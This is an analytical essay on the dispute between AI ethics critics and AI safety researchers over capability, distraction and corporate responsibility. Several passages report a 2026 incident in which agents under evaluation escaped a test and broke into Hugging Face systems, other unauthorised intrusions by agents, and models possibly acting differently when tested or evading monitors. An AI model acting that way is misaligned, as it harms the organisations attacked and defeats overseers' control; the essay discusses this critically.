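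In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaif and Myers West blamed AI safety organisations as well as companies for the neglect of these standards. They accused both of "safety revisionism", meaning that technologists had replaced established engineering methods with vaguer ones and cited an arms race and speculative existential threats to justify a higher tolerance for risk. They wanted democratic debate to decide how much risk to human life is acceptable. In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Sofia Guerra and Khlaif warned that governments were weakening nuclear regulation to supply data centres with electricity, and objected to plans to use generative AI in preparing reactor licensing documents.

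The institute's researchers therefore agree with AI safety researchers that AI could contribute to deaths on a large scale, and that a developer should have to prove a system safe before anyone relies on it. But they reject the usual explanation of the danger. They argue that AI is dangerous because it is less capable than companies claim (3), and that warnings about its future power help companies sell it to armies.

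Opponents of military AI may find that this concedes too much. If the objection to targeting software is that it picks the wrong people, an army can respond by promising better software. McQuillan thinks the harm comes from sorting people, so he would still object to a system that never made a mistake. Khlaif and Myers West also appeal to US national security, which is an awkward argument for someone who thinks US wars are unjust.

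Safety researchers see the assumption that a system behaves in use as it did in tests as the weak point. A valve can't detect a test, but a model that did might pass 3 million trials and then behave differently in use. Khlaif could answer that a regulator who refused to license any system engineers couldn't explain would keep that model out of a missile base too. Such a rule works only where someone has the power to refuse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still under evaluation, so requiring a licence for deployment would not have stopped them.

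### Who decides what counts as safe

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published "AI safety on whose terms?", an editorial in the journal Science. Nelson had helped lead the White House office that produced the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. They did not dispute that advanced AI might be dangerous, but argued that the prevailing technical research could not deal with AI's present or potential dangers without a sociotechnical approach. They observed that large companies were paying for safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their existing products. They also wrote that no group of experts, least of all technologists alone, should decide which risks count and whose values a safe system should follow.

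Lazar had written about the danger itself a few weeks earlier, when he, Narayanan and the programmer Jeremy Howard replied to the industry's one-sentence statement on extinction. They suspected that even most of its signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off. If so, they argued, governments should give more weight to urgent risks and strengthen the institutions that would have to deal with later ones.

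Researchers have since tried to turn the sociotechnical idea into tests. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that evaluators examine what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. They found that most existing evaluations covered only the model. The same approach suits catastrophic risks. To judge whether a model makes biological weapons more likely, an evaluator would check whether its advice is correct, whether a beginner gets further with it than with a search engine, and whether the firms that sell DNA screen their orders. An evaluator who made only the first check could greatly overestimate or underestimate the danger.

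Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a related case from philosophy. They point out that a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with, and whom politicians consult as experts. This is one reason they prefer the broad sense of AI safety, and they want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to take part in the same political discussions. Kirk-Giannini has also co-written a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, so his wish to include bias in the field does not come from indifference to catastrophe.

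A fairness researcher might decline the invitation to treat bias as a branch of AI safety, because the people who fund and lead AI safety could gain influence over work they used to ignore. Like Lazar and Nelson, she could ask Harding and Kirk-Giannini on whose terms the two fields would merge.

Safety researchers can object that a larger group of decision-makers can decide how much risk to accept but can't find out how much there is. If engineers can't tell whether a model is deceiving them, a citizens' panel can't either. Sociotechnical research includes technical work by definition, so the disagreement is largely about how to divide funding. Someone who fears that studies of public participation take money from research on deception is making the distraction claim in reverse.

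### Exceptions or a substantial middle

These writers could be a few exceptions or the best-known members of a large group, but they are certainly influential. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a policy report on AI and global security, distinguishes three views of AI, as a mirage, a normal technology, and a path to autonomous power. It relies mostly on the last two and uses the first as a caution against hype. The view that AI is fake, which Newton attributed to AI's outside critics, thus plays a smaller part in the report than Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology.

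Lists of catastrophic risks have also come to include ideas that critics of the takeover story favour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) covers six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. Gradual loss of control resembles the risk Kasirzadeh describes, and environmental damage has long been a concern of AI ethics.

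The writers are less independent of one another than they look, however. Lazar and Narayanan wrote their reply to the extinction statement together, and Narayanan and Kapoor explained their position by comparing it with Kasirzadeh's. Some others in the middle came from AI safety. Kasirzadeh's examples of scholars who study existential risk without necessarily accepting the decisive picture include Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a critic of the pause letter's approach, but also Dan Hendrycks. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement.

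Published papers don't show how many other critics accept part of the case for catastrophic risk, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4 percent of their sample as not engaging with the tensions between the two fields. Measuring this would take a survey with separate questions on how likely people think a catastrophe is, by which route, and how much of the available money should go to preventing it.

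These writers also disagree on the largest policy question, whether to centralise control over AI, so the word "middle" is misleading if it suggests they could agree on a compromise. Narayanan and Kapoor consider compromise unlikely to work. In their view, central control might contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power, while open models would spread power but might release one. Kasirzadeh thinks governments can combine central oversight of the most advanced systems with separate monitoring of everything else. The two sides would disagree about a bill to license the largest models, though both want more research on AI's risks and better monitoring of its effects. Their main arguments also predate the attack on Hugging Face, so we can't tell from them how many critics have since changed their minds about autonomous systems.

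## Disagreement over how capable AI systems are

Critics who replied in public to the attack on Hugging Face disagreed about what it showed. Some treated it as evidence about AI and others as evidence about OpenAI's management. Part of the confusion is that people on both sides tend to run together four claims:

- AI fails at the tasks companies sell it for.
- Language models do not understand the language they produce.
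- AGI is not a coherent goal.
- AI will not soon act dangerously on its own.

The claim that AI fails at its job is the core of belief 3, and the claim that AGI is incoherent is half of belief 4. The claim about dangerous action is close to belief 5, that loss of control is a negligible risk, but it covers only the near future and includes harm that stops short of losing control. None of the eight beliefs is about whether models understand, but outsiders often think a critic who says that models don't understand means that they don't work.

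### Who makes each claim

Fairness researchers have the best evidence that AI fails at its tasks, because Raji and her colleagues collected hundreds of such failures. The AI Now Institute's *Consulting the Record* makes the broadest version of the claim, listing among its main conclusions that AI's benefits are "overstated and underproven". Civil-rights lawyers and unions usually make the claim about one product at a time.

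*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which predates ChatGPT, makes the best-known argument that language models don't understand language. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and eventually takes one person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help, because it has never connected any word with a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means.

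Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, since people have written a great deal about them, and companies now train many models on images as well. Bender's argument is compatible with this, because she can say that the reader supplies the meaning. But it is compatible with any improvement in the advice, so we can't use it to predict how good the advice will become. Gebru made the same objection for a more practical reason, telling The Markup that calling models intelligent lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems".

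*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case against AGI as a goal. It describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. Researchers use the term as if they agreed on its meaning, and the vagueness of the goal makes it harder to frame testable hypotheses. They treat choices about values as technical ones. A goal may win support through money or luck rather than merit. Researchers put off deciding what a system is for, because a general system is supposed to do everything, and people outside the field get little say in any of this. The paper recommends pursuing several specific goals at once, chosen by people from more disciplines and communities.

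Philip Ball, a science writer, reports in Prospect that when he asks proponents of AGI whether it would have empathy, they tend to say no. He concludes that the term covers whichever abilities are commercially useful and perhaps achievable, and that it is "utterly arbitrary and scientifically meaningless" as a description of human intelligence. Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, also says the concept is not scientifically grounded, according to Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman*.

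These arguments show that people pursuing AGI have no agreed definition of it. They don't show that advanced AI would be harmless or that every definition of AGI is incoherent, and a company could adopt a narrow definition and pursue it consistently. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, one of the sixteen people who wrote the 2025 paper, told Reuters in 2023 that she shared the concern about existential risk.

Fewer people defend the claim that AI won't soon act dangerously on its own, though those who do are well known. In October 2024 Alex Hanna told Business Insider that the dystopia she expected was one in which employers buy oversold tools, lay off their staff and hire them back at lower pay. She used an obscenity to dismiss the idea of a masterful AI taking over the world. The table shows what members of each group have said in print.

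| Group | AI fails at its job | Models don't understand | AGI isn't a coherent goal | AI won't soon act dangerously on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness researchers | Yes, with case evidence | Mostly silent | Mostly silent | Raji and colleagues, in 2022 |
| Critical theorists and STS scholars | Often | Bender and others | Often | Bender, Gebru and Hanna |
| Labour organisers | About particular products | Silent | Silent | Mostly silent, but Weingarten disagrees |
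| Civil-rights advocates | About particular products | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Critics who accept part of the case for catastrophic risk | About military AI, among other uses | Mostly silent | Narayanan and Kapoor, about superintelligence | Divided |

### Danger without reliability or understanding

Someone could accept that AI fails at the tasks it is used for, that models understand nothing and that AGI is an incoherent concept, and still expect AI to do serious harm on its own.

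Suppose an AI agent gets into a protected computer system once in every 200 attempts. It would be useless as a product, since it fails 99.5 percent of the time. But if 1,000 copies each try once, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets in is 1 − 0.995^1,000, or more than 99 percent. The real chance would be lower, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way. Still, an error rate that would disqualify a program from deciding benefits claims, where nearly every decision must be right, may hardly matter to an intruder who needs to succeed only once.

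A program doesn't need to understand anything to cause harm. A computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, can disable thousands of computers. An agent that is very good at finding security holes is dangerous even if it can do little else, and researchers can count the holes it finds without defining artificial general intelligence (AGI).

AI's failures at ordinary work, unlike the claims about understanding and AGI, give critics some reason to doubt an AI takeover. An agent that loses track of a long task is less likely to carry out a long plan against its overseers.

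### The evidence of 2026

Evidence of AI's abilities grew during 2026, most visibly in hacking and mathematics. In September, 27 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, complained in a declaration that AI companies were using large open problems to show off their tools and rushing out the results, according to Ringer (2026), *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*. Their complaint was about the companies' conduct, and it would make little sense if the tools were useless. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In November, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a mathematician at Anthropic said he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from the company's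 chatbot, Claude, though nobody had verified the proof.

Since agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic has disclosed four other cases of agents entering another organisation's systems without authorisation, and Meta has disclosed one, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Pond (2026) reported in *The Month in AI* that OpenAI called the July breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and expected such incidents to become more common.

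These events make it hard to argue that AI can't do difficult things. They are much weaker evidence about whether a program can decide fairly who gets disability support. People can check whether a proof is correct or a break-in succeeded, but a welfare office may not learn for years that it has been turning away the wrong people. AI can therefore be remarkable at mathematics while many of the products companies sell to governments still fail.

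### Critics who kept their view

Gebru's view did not change. On 1 October she told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that technology executives were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. She accused them of seeking "self-policing" to avoid liability under existing laws. Two days earlier, several of the largest AI companies had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Her second accusation reasonably described what they had just done, and it would do so even if their systems were extremely powerful.

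In an interview published on 5 November, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru told Duran (2026) that "magical machine gods don't exist". She recalled that when she asked Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, he answered that it would not kill everyone but AI could. In her view, executives are saying that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if somebody else does.

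She also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had been playing up the danger as they prepared to sell shares to the public, and that they were now using it as an excuse not to sell them. Both could be true at different times. But if warnings of danger serve the companies whether or not they sell shares, it is hard to say what the companies could have done that would count against her theory.

When someone on X asked Gebru to debunk an account of the Hugging Face attack, she replied that she had not spent decades in research to explain that the Cookie Monster wasn't real. She was joking about the idea of a conscious machine, and the account did describe the agents in very human terms, but her reply did not address whether software had done something harmful that nobody had asked it to do. Her comments on mathematics are similar. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, an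 Argentine summary of her views, she thinks OpenAI uses advanced mathematics to impress the public with a superintelligence that does not yet exist, which could be true even if every proof is correct.

Bender has said less about the incidents. In May, before they happened, Bender and Hanna (2026) mocked Senator Bernie Sanders's "descent into doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, after he hosted a panel on AI as an existential threat. In the autumn she complained to Ball about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She meant that journalists believed people in the industry, whether optimists or pessimists, and consulted everyone else only as sceptics.

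Ball shared her complaint. The autumn's alarm began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a colleague there, put the chance above 10 percent within ten years. Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked what the estimates were based on. Ball has a point, because being good at building a system doesn't make someone good at forecasting what it will do to the world. But he then wrote that the real argument against such claims is about their "framing", not the probabilities. Readers need an argument about probabilities to judge whether 10 percent is too high.

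Ball accepts that malicious people could use AI to disrupt essential internet services and perhaps to help build biological weapons, but adds that none of these risks requires a machine powerful enough to eliminate humanity. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, takes a similar position in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. The July attack is consistent with both views, since even the investigators' report did not describe agents of superhuman intelligence.

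### Corporate negligence

Other critics took the attack very seriously but blamed the company. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked at OpenAI, told Amanpour and Company (2026) on 3 September that it was a story about "OpenAI's lack of responsibility". She said OpenAI had trained the agents to attack computer systems, tested them without basic precautions, and admitted that it would easily have caught them with proper monitoring. She thought talk of rogue agents suited OpenAI because it made the company look blameless and its products unstoppable. She said a lone researcher whose worm had escaped from a badly built test would be in a lot of trouble.

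Talia Ringer, a computer scientist who helped write the 2025 paper on AGI, argued that warnings about machines that might destroy humanity let companies "launder responsibility to the tools they build". Barrett (2026) objected in *Making Sense of AI Dread?* that chief executives describe an existential threat as if they were "passive witnesses" to it. Both express belief 8, that companies can and must answer for what they build.

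Khlaaf holds belief 8 but not the strong form of belief 5. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the attack, had written that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Khlaaf completely disagreed, partly because OpenAI had not given the investigators its system logs. She denies that the agents had intentions, but she thinks people could build AI in a way that had a runaway, catastrophic effect, as with any other technology. A nuclear reaction can get out of control, as at Chernobyl, without the power station being intelligent. If large companies are often negligent, the risk of a catastrophe caused by negligence is too large to ignore.

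The blogger Scott Alexander had already answered this reading in July, in *The Hugging Face Incident* on Astral Codex Ten. He conceded that OpenAI might have botched the test and that in some sense the AI was only doing what it was told, but he thought this missed the point, because misaligned AI behaves that way. The two explanations are compatible, since poor security explains why the agents were able to leave the test and their training explains why they tried. Khlaaf would add that OpenAI also chose the training.

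The two sides still disagree about whether competent engineering would be enough. Khlaaf thinks developers control these systems and should stop building such harmful abilities into them. Many safety researchers would agree that developers should stop, but they expect monitoring and isolation to become less dependable as agents get better at evading them. The two sides are closer on regulation than their language suggests. Khlaaf said that while at OpenAI she had recommended rules as strict as those for nuclear power to colleagues who expected an AI takeover, although she didn't expect one herself. She now wants mandatory government audits, with auditors the company does not choose.

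### The left-wing case for taking the danger seriously

David Futrelle argued in The Nation on 14 September that progressive critics should have been the first to raise the alarm after the summer's incidents. A "surprisingly large subset" of them had dismissed the reports as marketing. Newport calls such marketing "doom trolling", or frightening the public to convince investors that a product is powerful.

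Futrelle admitted that the theory had some logic, since years of dark predictions had not stopped investors from giving the companies huge sums. But he couldn't see how an employee who attacked Anthropic as he left was advertising it. Outside investigators had also exposed many of the incidents, which companies seeking publicity would presumably have announced themselves. He also cited a Pew poll in which the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026. The poll is his weakest evidence, because a message can frighten the public and still attract investors. His point about outside investigators is much stronger, since it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

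His strongest argument for critics who doubt the takeover story is that the danger doesn't depend on it, since a criminal could direct a similar group of agents at a water treatment plant. *Surely AI Safety Legislation Is A No-Brainer*, in Current Affairs, had made a similar argument. Despite doubting that a self-improving AI would wipe out humanity, it called for strict laws because even an unlikely engineered pandemic would be too great a risk. An essay in Common Dreams went further and called it "an act of faith" to assume that AI will always obey.

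Futrelle and Sanders take the danger seriously, but neither is a critic who changed sides over the summer. Sanders had already convened American and Chinese experts on uncontrolled AI in April. Public changes of mind are rare among the critics. Kapoor and Narayanan made some concessions on cyberattacks, but that was in May, before the summer. In September, Weingarten said warnings about rogue agents were "no longer" science fiction, which implies that she once thought they were. She had already expressed some concern, though, so her view may have shifted only a little.

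### What would settle each claim

A buyer can find out whether a product fails at its job by running it alongside the people it would replace, then counting the errors and the cost of correcting them. Testing claims about AI products in general requires a random sample of products in use. To estimate the share of failing products to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, a researcher would need about 385 products and a list of deployed products to draw them from, which few governments keep.

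Whether models understand depends on what "understand" means. If it means having an internal representation of the things words describe, researchers can look for one. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model on nothing but sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This is evidence against the view that such models learn only which symbol follows which. Bender could reply that a game board is different from the real things words describe, such as bears, and that the researchers knew what the pieces were but the model didn't. If she would say the same about any result, the question is philosophical and no experiment will settle it.

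No experiment will show that AGI is a coherent goal. Its supporters would have to write a definition precise enough for rival companies to agree in advance on which systems would meet it. Recent usage is not that precise. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", but nobody has a unit for measuring that.

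AI agents have already done serious unauthorised things that nobody asked for, which refutes the weakest form of the claim that AI won't soon act dangerously on its own. The stronger form, that agents won't escape correction and cause a catastrophe, is still open. A single clear case could refute it, such as agents that kept operating after their owners had tried to shut them down, but confirming it would take time, and critics would have to say how many years "soon" covers. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that we would see existential dangers coming and have time to change course. The July attack fits his prediction so far, because it was a warning and not a disaster. Cotra doubts that there will be another warning as clear, since later agents could hide their tracks better.

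A further test could distinguish Khlaaf's explanation from Alexander's. OpenAI could run the same agents in a properly isolated environment and tell them which systems were off limits. If they stayed within the limits, carelessness would explain most of what happened in July. If they kept trying to get out, carelessness would explain the damage but not the attempt. Khlaaf has said she would also want to know, among other things, what data OpenAI trained the agents on and what behaviour it rewarded. OpenAI holds those records, and outsiders can't check its account unless the law makes the company hand them over.

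## Disagreement over whether to oppose AI safety researchers or work with them

Advocates in both AI ethics and AI safety want laws that would make companies such as OpenAI open their records to outsiders. Yet some critics won't campaign for such laws alongside AI safety researchers. Observers most often explain this by the distraction claim, that concern about future AI risks draws attention away from present harms, and they tend to assume all the critics make it.

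### The distraction claim as an argument

Swoboda and colleagues turned the claim into an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves. It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks. And it leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet.
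2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Against premise 1, they argue that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the risks. A company that frightened people about its own technology would also be inviting regulation. Against premise 2, they argue that attention and money are not always fixed, and that people who worry about extinction may pay more attention to smaller risks too. They accept that there may be some distraction, because someone worried about bias may want to spend money on cleaning up training data, which someone worried about existential risk may consider useless.

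Their reconstruction makes the claim easier to refute than it needs to be. Premise 1 requires all four effects, but a critic needs only one, provided it takes resources such as public attention, research money or legislators' time away from people who work on present harms. Each of these losses would need its own evidence.

The most widely supported objection is that talk of a future AI disaster takes attention away from known problems. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday, and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch asked for more attention to known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. Melanie Mitchell made a similar complaint to *El País*. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*, appeals to the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely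 ignore it. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to drop the subject altogether, but it doesn't settle how much space a newspaper should give it.

Complaints about money come mainly from critical scholars and the fifth group. Kate Crawford made one in 2016, Jacob Metcalf objected to the funding of congressional fellowships, and Lazar and Nelson criticised how companies divided their spending.

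The version about law-making is the most accusatory. Gebru has said that people who invest heavily in AI companies use the story of AI as an existential threat as a diversion. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote that companies use such talk to appear concerned about safety and politicians use it to hide their failure to deal with present problems.

Most published fairness research makes none of these claims, and neither do the main civil-rights organisations in their bills and lawsuits. Unions do accuse companies of misleading legislators to weaken the law, but by promising prosperity rather than warning of extinction. The AFL-CIO says members of Congress and the White House have tried to shield the industry from liability "under the guise of being 'pro-innovation'".

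Some executives also make the distraction claim. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the emphasis on existential risk at the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Both men's companies had products that strict rules on advanced models might affect, so if a claim is suspect because it suits a company, this one is suspect too.

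### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives draw public attention away from those harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. All participants in the first and third were American, and half of those in the second were British. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

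Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. In the first study they also raised ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points, the opposite of what would be expected if they distracted people from those harms. Overall, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

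One contrary result came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at the usual 5 percent level would produce three or four significant results by chance even if no effect were real, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the result narrowly missed the 0.05 threshold (adjusted *P* = 0.051). The third and largest study found a rise of 0.11 points. Its reported *P* value of 0.45 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42. Reading about extinction could still distract people slightly from immediate harms, but a large effect is unlikely.

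The experiment's design favoured AI safety, because participants rated each risk separately and could raise one rating without lowering another. Newsrooms have limited space, so a story about extinction may replace one about a benefits system. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings of the risks and support for AI policies in some studies, but their main test relies on the separate ratings. They measured responses soon after participants had read five headlines, and years of news may have a different effect.

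Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks did "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary by someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously, treated the result as proof that the distraction claim is false. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to chatbots, the experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals are being distracted, but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

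Campaigners for AI regulation have found another reason to doubt that fear of extinction crowds out other concerns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public. They thought people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and see no connection with their own lives. Concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health, which they checked by testing messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, fear of extinction is too weak to draw much public concern away from present harms. Extinction could still take up legislators' time, because a few well-connected experts can influence a committee without mobilising the public.

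### Money and legislation

AI ethics loses research money to AI safety only to the extent that donors would otherwise have given that money to AI ethics. If donors give $100 million to AI safety, the loss is $2 million if 2 percent would otherwise have gone to AI ethics and $50 million if 50 percent would have. AI ethics loses almost nothing when the donor would otherwise have paid for pandemic research, but it loses nearly the full amount when a government agency must divide a fixed AI research budget between the two fields. The complaint that AI safety diverts money from AI ethics is therefore more plausible about public grants than about the donations of effective altruists.

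Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence that donors continued to fund AI ethics organisations while concern about extinction grew. That funding might still have grown faster without the competition. Measuring any such loss would take a study of what particular funders considered and turned down.

AI safety organisations also spend money on present harms. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million. In *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, an announcement on the institute's website, Hardin (2026) described the campaign's audience as Americans already feeling the effects of AI. The following month the institute joined Florida's state agencies in a project on harm from AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or partners. Fairness researchers may not be reassured, because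 a wealthy organisation can influence which present harms get attention. Parents worried about chatbots may then get more help than defendants whom the police identified with face recognition.

Swoboda and colleagues point out that President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs, and that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. These examples refute the claim that fear of extinction drove present harms out of law-making, but they don't show that legislators gave present harms as much time as they would have without that fear.

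Swoboda and colleagues also defend the British summit's emphasis on existential risk. They say international meetings on climate change naturally put global warming ahead of habitat loss. But that comparison holds only if the risk of extinction is as central to AI as warming is to climate change, which critics dispute.

### Warnings as marketing

Belief 6 combines the distraction claim with the claim that talk of extinction serves companies. On the day the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion was reasonable, since 11 of the first 30 people on the list worked for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. But most of the other 19 were academics, and one was the climate writer Bill McKibben, who had no AI product to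 promote.

The claim that AI warnings are marketing can mean that executives don't believe their own warnings, or that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone believes them. The calls for a slowdown in 2026 are mainly relevant to the first meaning. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to slow down.

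A warning is good evidence of belief only if someone who did not believe it would be unlikely to give it. Amodei's essay doesn't easily meet this standard. An executive might ask every company to slow down out of fear or to protect a lead, and Anthropic committed itself to only the first of his three proposals. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that month is much better evidence because, as Futrelle argued, it is hard to see as advertising.

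Swoboda and colleagues add an example from 2024, when whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged in a complaint to American financial regulators that the company's staff agreements kept employees from warning the authorities about risks from its technology. A company that saw alarm as good advertising would have less reason to restrict such warnings, although it might still want to decide who gives them.

Although Coxon was sincere, his warning may still have helped Anthropic, since an investor might read it as a sign that the company's systems were very powerful. In this second sense, the marketing claim is about the effects of warnings rather than the motives behind them. Researchers could test it by comparing how investors and customers respond to warnings from a company's staff with how they respond to ordinary product announcements. Without such a comparison, the claim that alarm sells AI rests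 mainly on plausibility.

### Who signed the statements on extinction and superintelligence

A critic's signature on a statement is some evidence of what they believe, but it shows only that they accept the text, not that they share the reasons behind it. The security expert Bruce Schneier, for example, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, like dealing with pandemics and nuclear war. Days later he explained on his blog that he did not think AI would make humanity extinct. He had taken the statement to mean that AI was a serious risk of the same order as the other two. Later that year he and Nathan Sanders criticised the "doomsayers".

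Two people from the fifth group, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, also signed the extinction statement, as did Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Andrew Critch and David Krueger signed both this statement and the one that FAccT's executive committee issued the following month, so they evidently saw no conflict between the two. Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji signed only the FAccT statement. The law professors Martha Minow and Laurence Tribe signed the extinction statement, but its prominent signatories do not include the leaders of the main unions or civil-rights organisations.

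The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. More than 71,000 people had signed by July 2026, including 5,000 through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories the institute promoted included Bengio, Hinton, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and five Nobel laureates. None of the promoted signatories was a fairness researcher or a union leader, and the closest to a rights advocate was Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and former UN human-rights chief.

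Signing the statement against building superintelligence for now did not commit anyone to a particular law. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, supported it as a way to show that many people share the concern, without necessarily asking for a specific policy in the short term. A critic who wanted audits next year could reasonably have ignored the statement without disagreeing with it.

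### The Pro-Human declaration

Labour organisations and AI safety groups both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of 33 principles that a coalition drafted at several workshops and ratified in New Orleans that March. The labour endorsers included the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the safety groups included the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. The consumer group Public Citizen also endorsed it. Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Ralph Nader signed as individuals.

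One principle repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence in almost the same words as the 2025 statement. Others would require an off switch for powerful systems and forbid designs that resist shutdown. This is evidence that the unions that signed don't hold belief 5, that loss of control is negligible. It is not conclusive, because a signatory that likes 30 of the 33 principles may accept the other three. But signatories could register reservations, and the unions registered none. The Project Liberty Institute, for example, noted that some of the liability provisions needed more work.

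Meredith Whittaker's signature is more surprising. She was among the critics of the 2023 statements, later co-wrote the AI Now Institute's paper on military AI, and now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. Her signature shows that a prominent critic of AI companies can find common ground with AI safety campaigners. She could have signed without expecting a machine takeover, because the declaration also covers privacy, monopolies and corporate liability.

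The preamble's drafters wrote that "an influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity, which is close to what Gebru and Torres say of the movement they call TESCREAL. Globaïa, which had publicised their data, endorsed the declaration. So did Effective Altruism Estonia, part of a movement that Gebru and Torres include in TESCREAL. An AI safety campaign can therefore attack transhumanism, and people who hold part of belief 7 can join it.

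The declaration includes four principles on children, family and addiction, but none on discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. It calls for broadly shared prosperity, but not for workers' right to bargain over AI. Unions could add that demand elsewhere, but a civil-rights organisation that signed would have endorsed a general programme for AI that omitted discrimination, its main concern.

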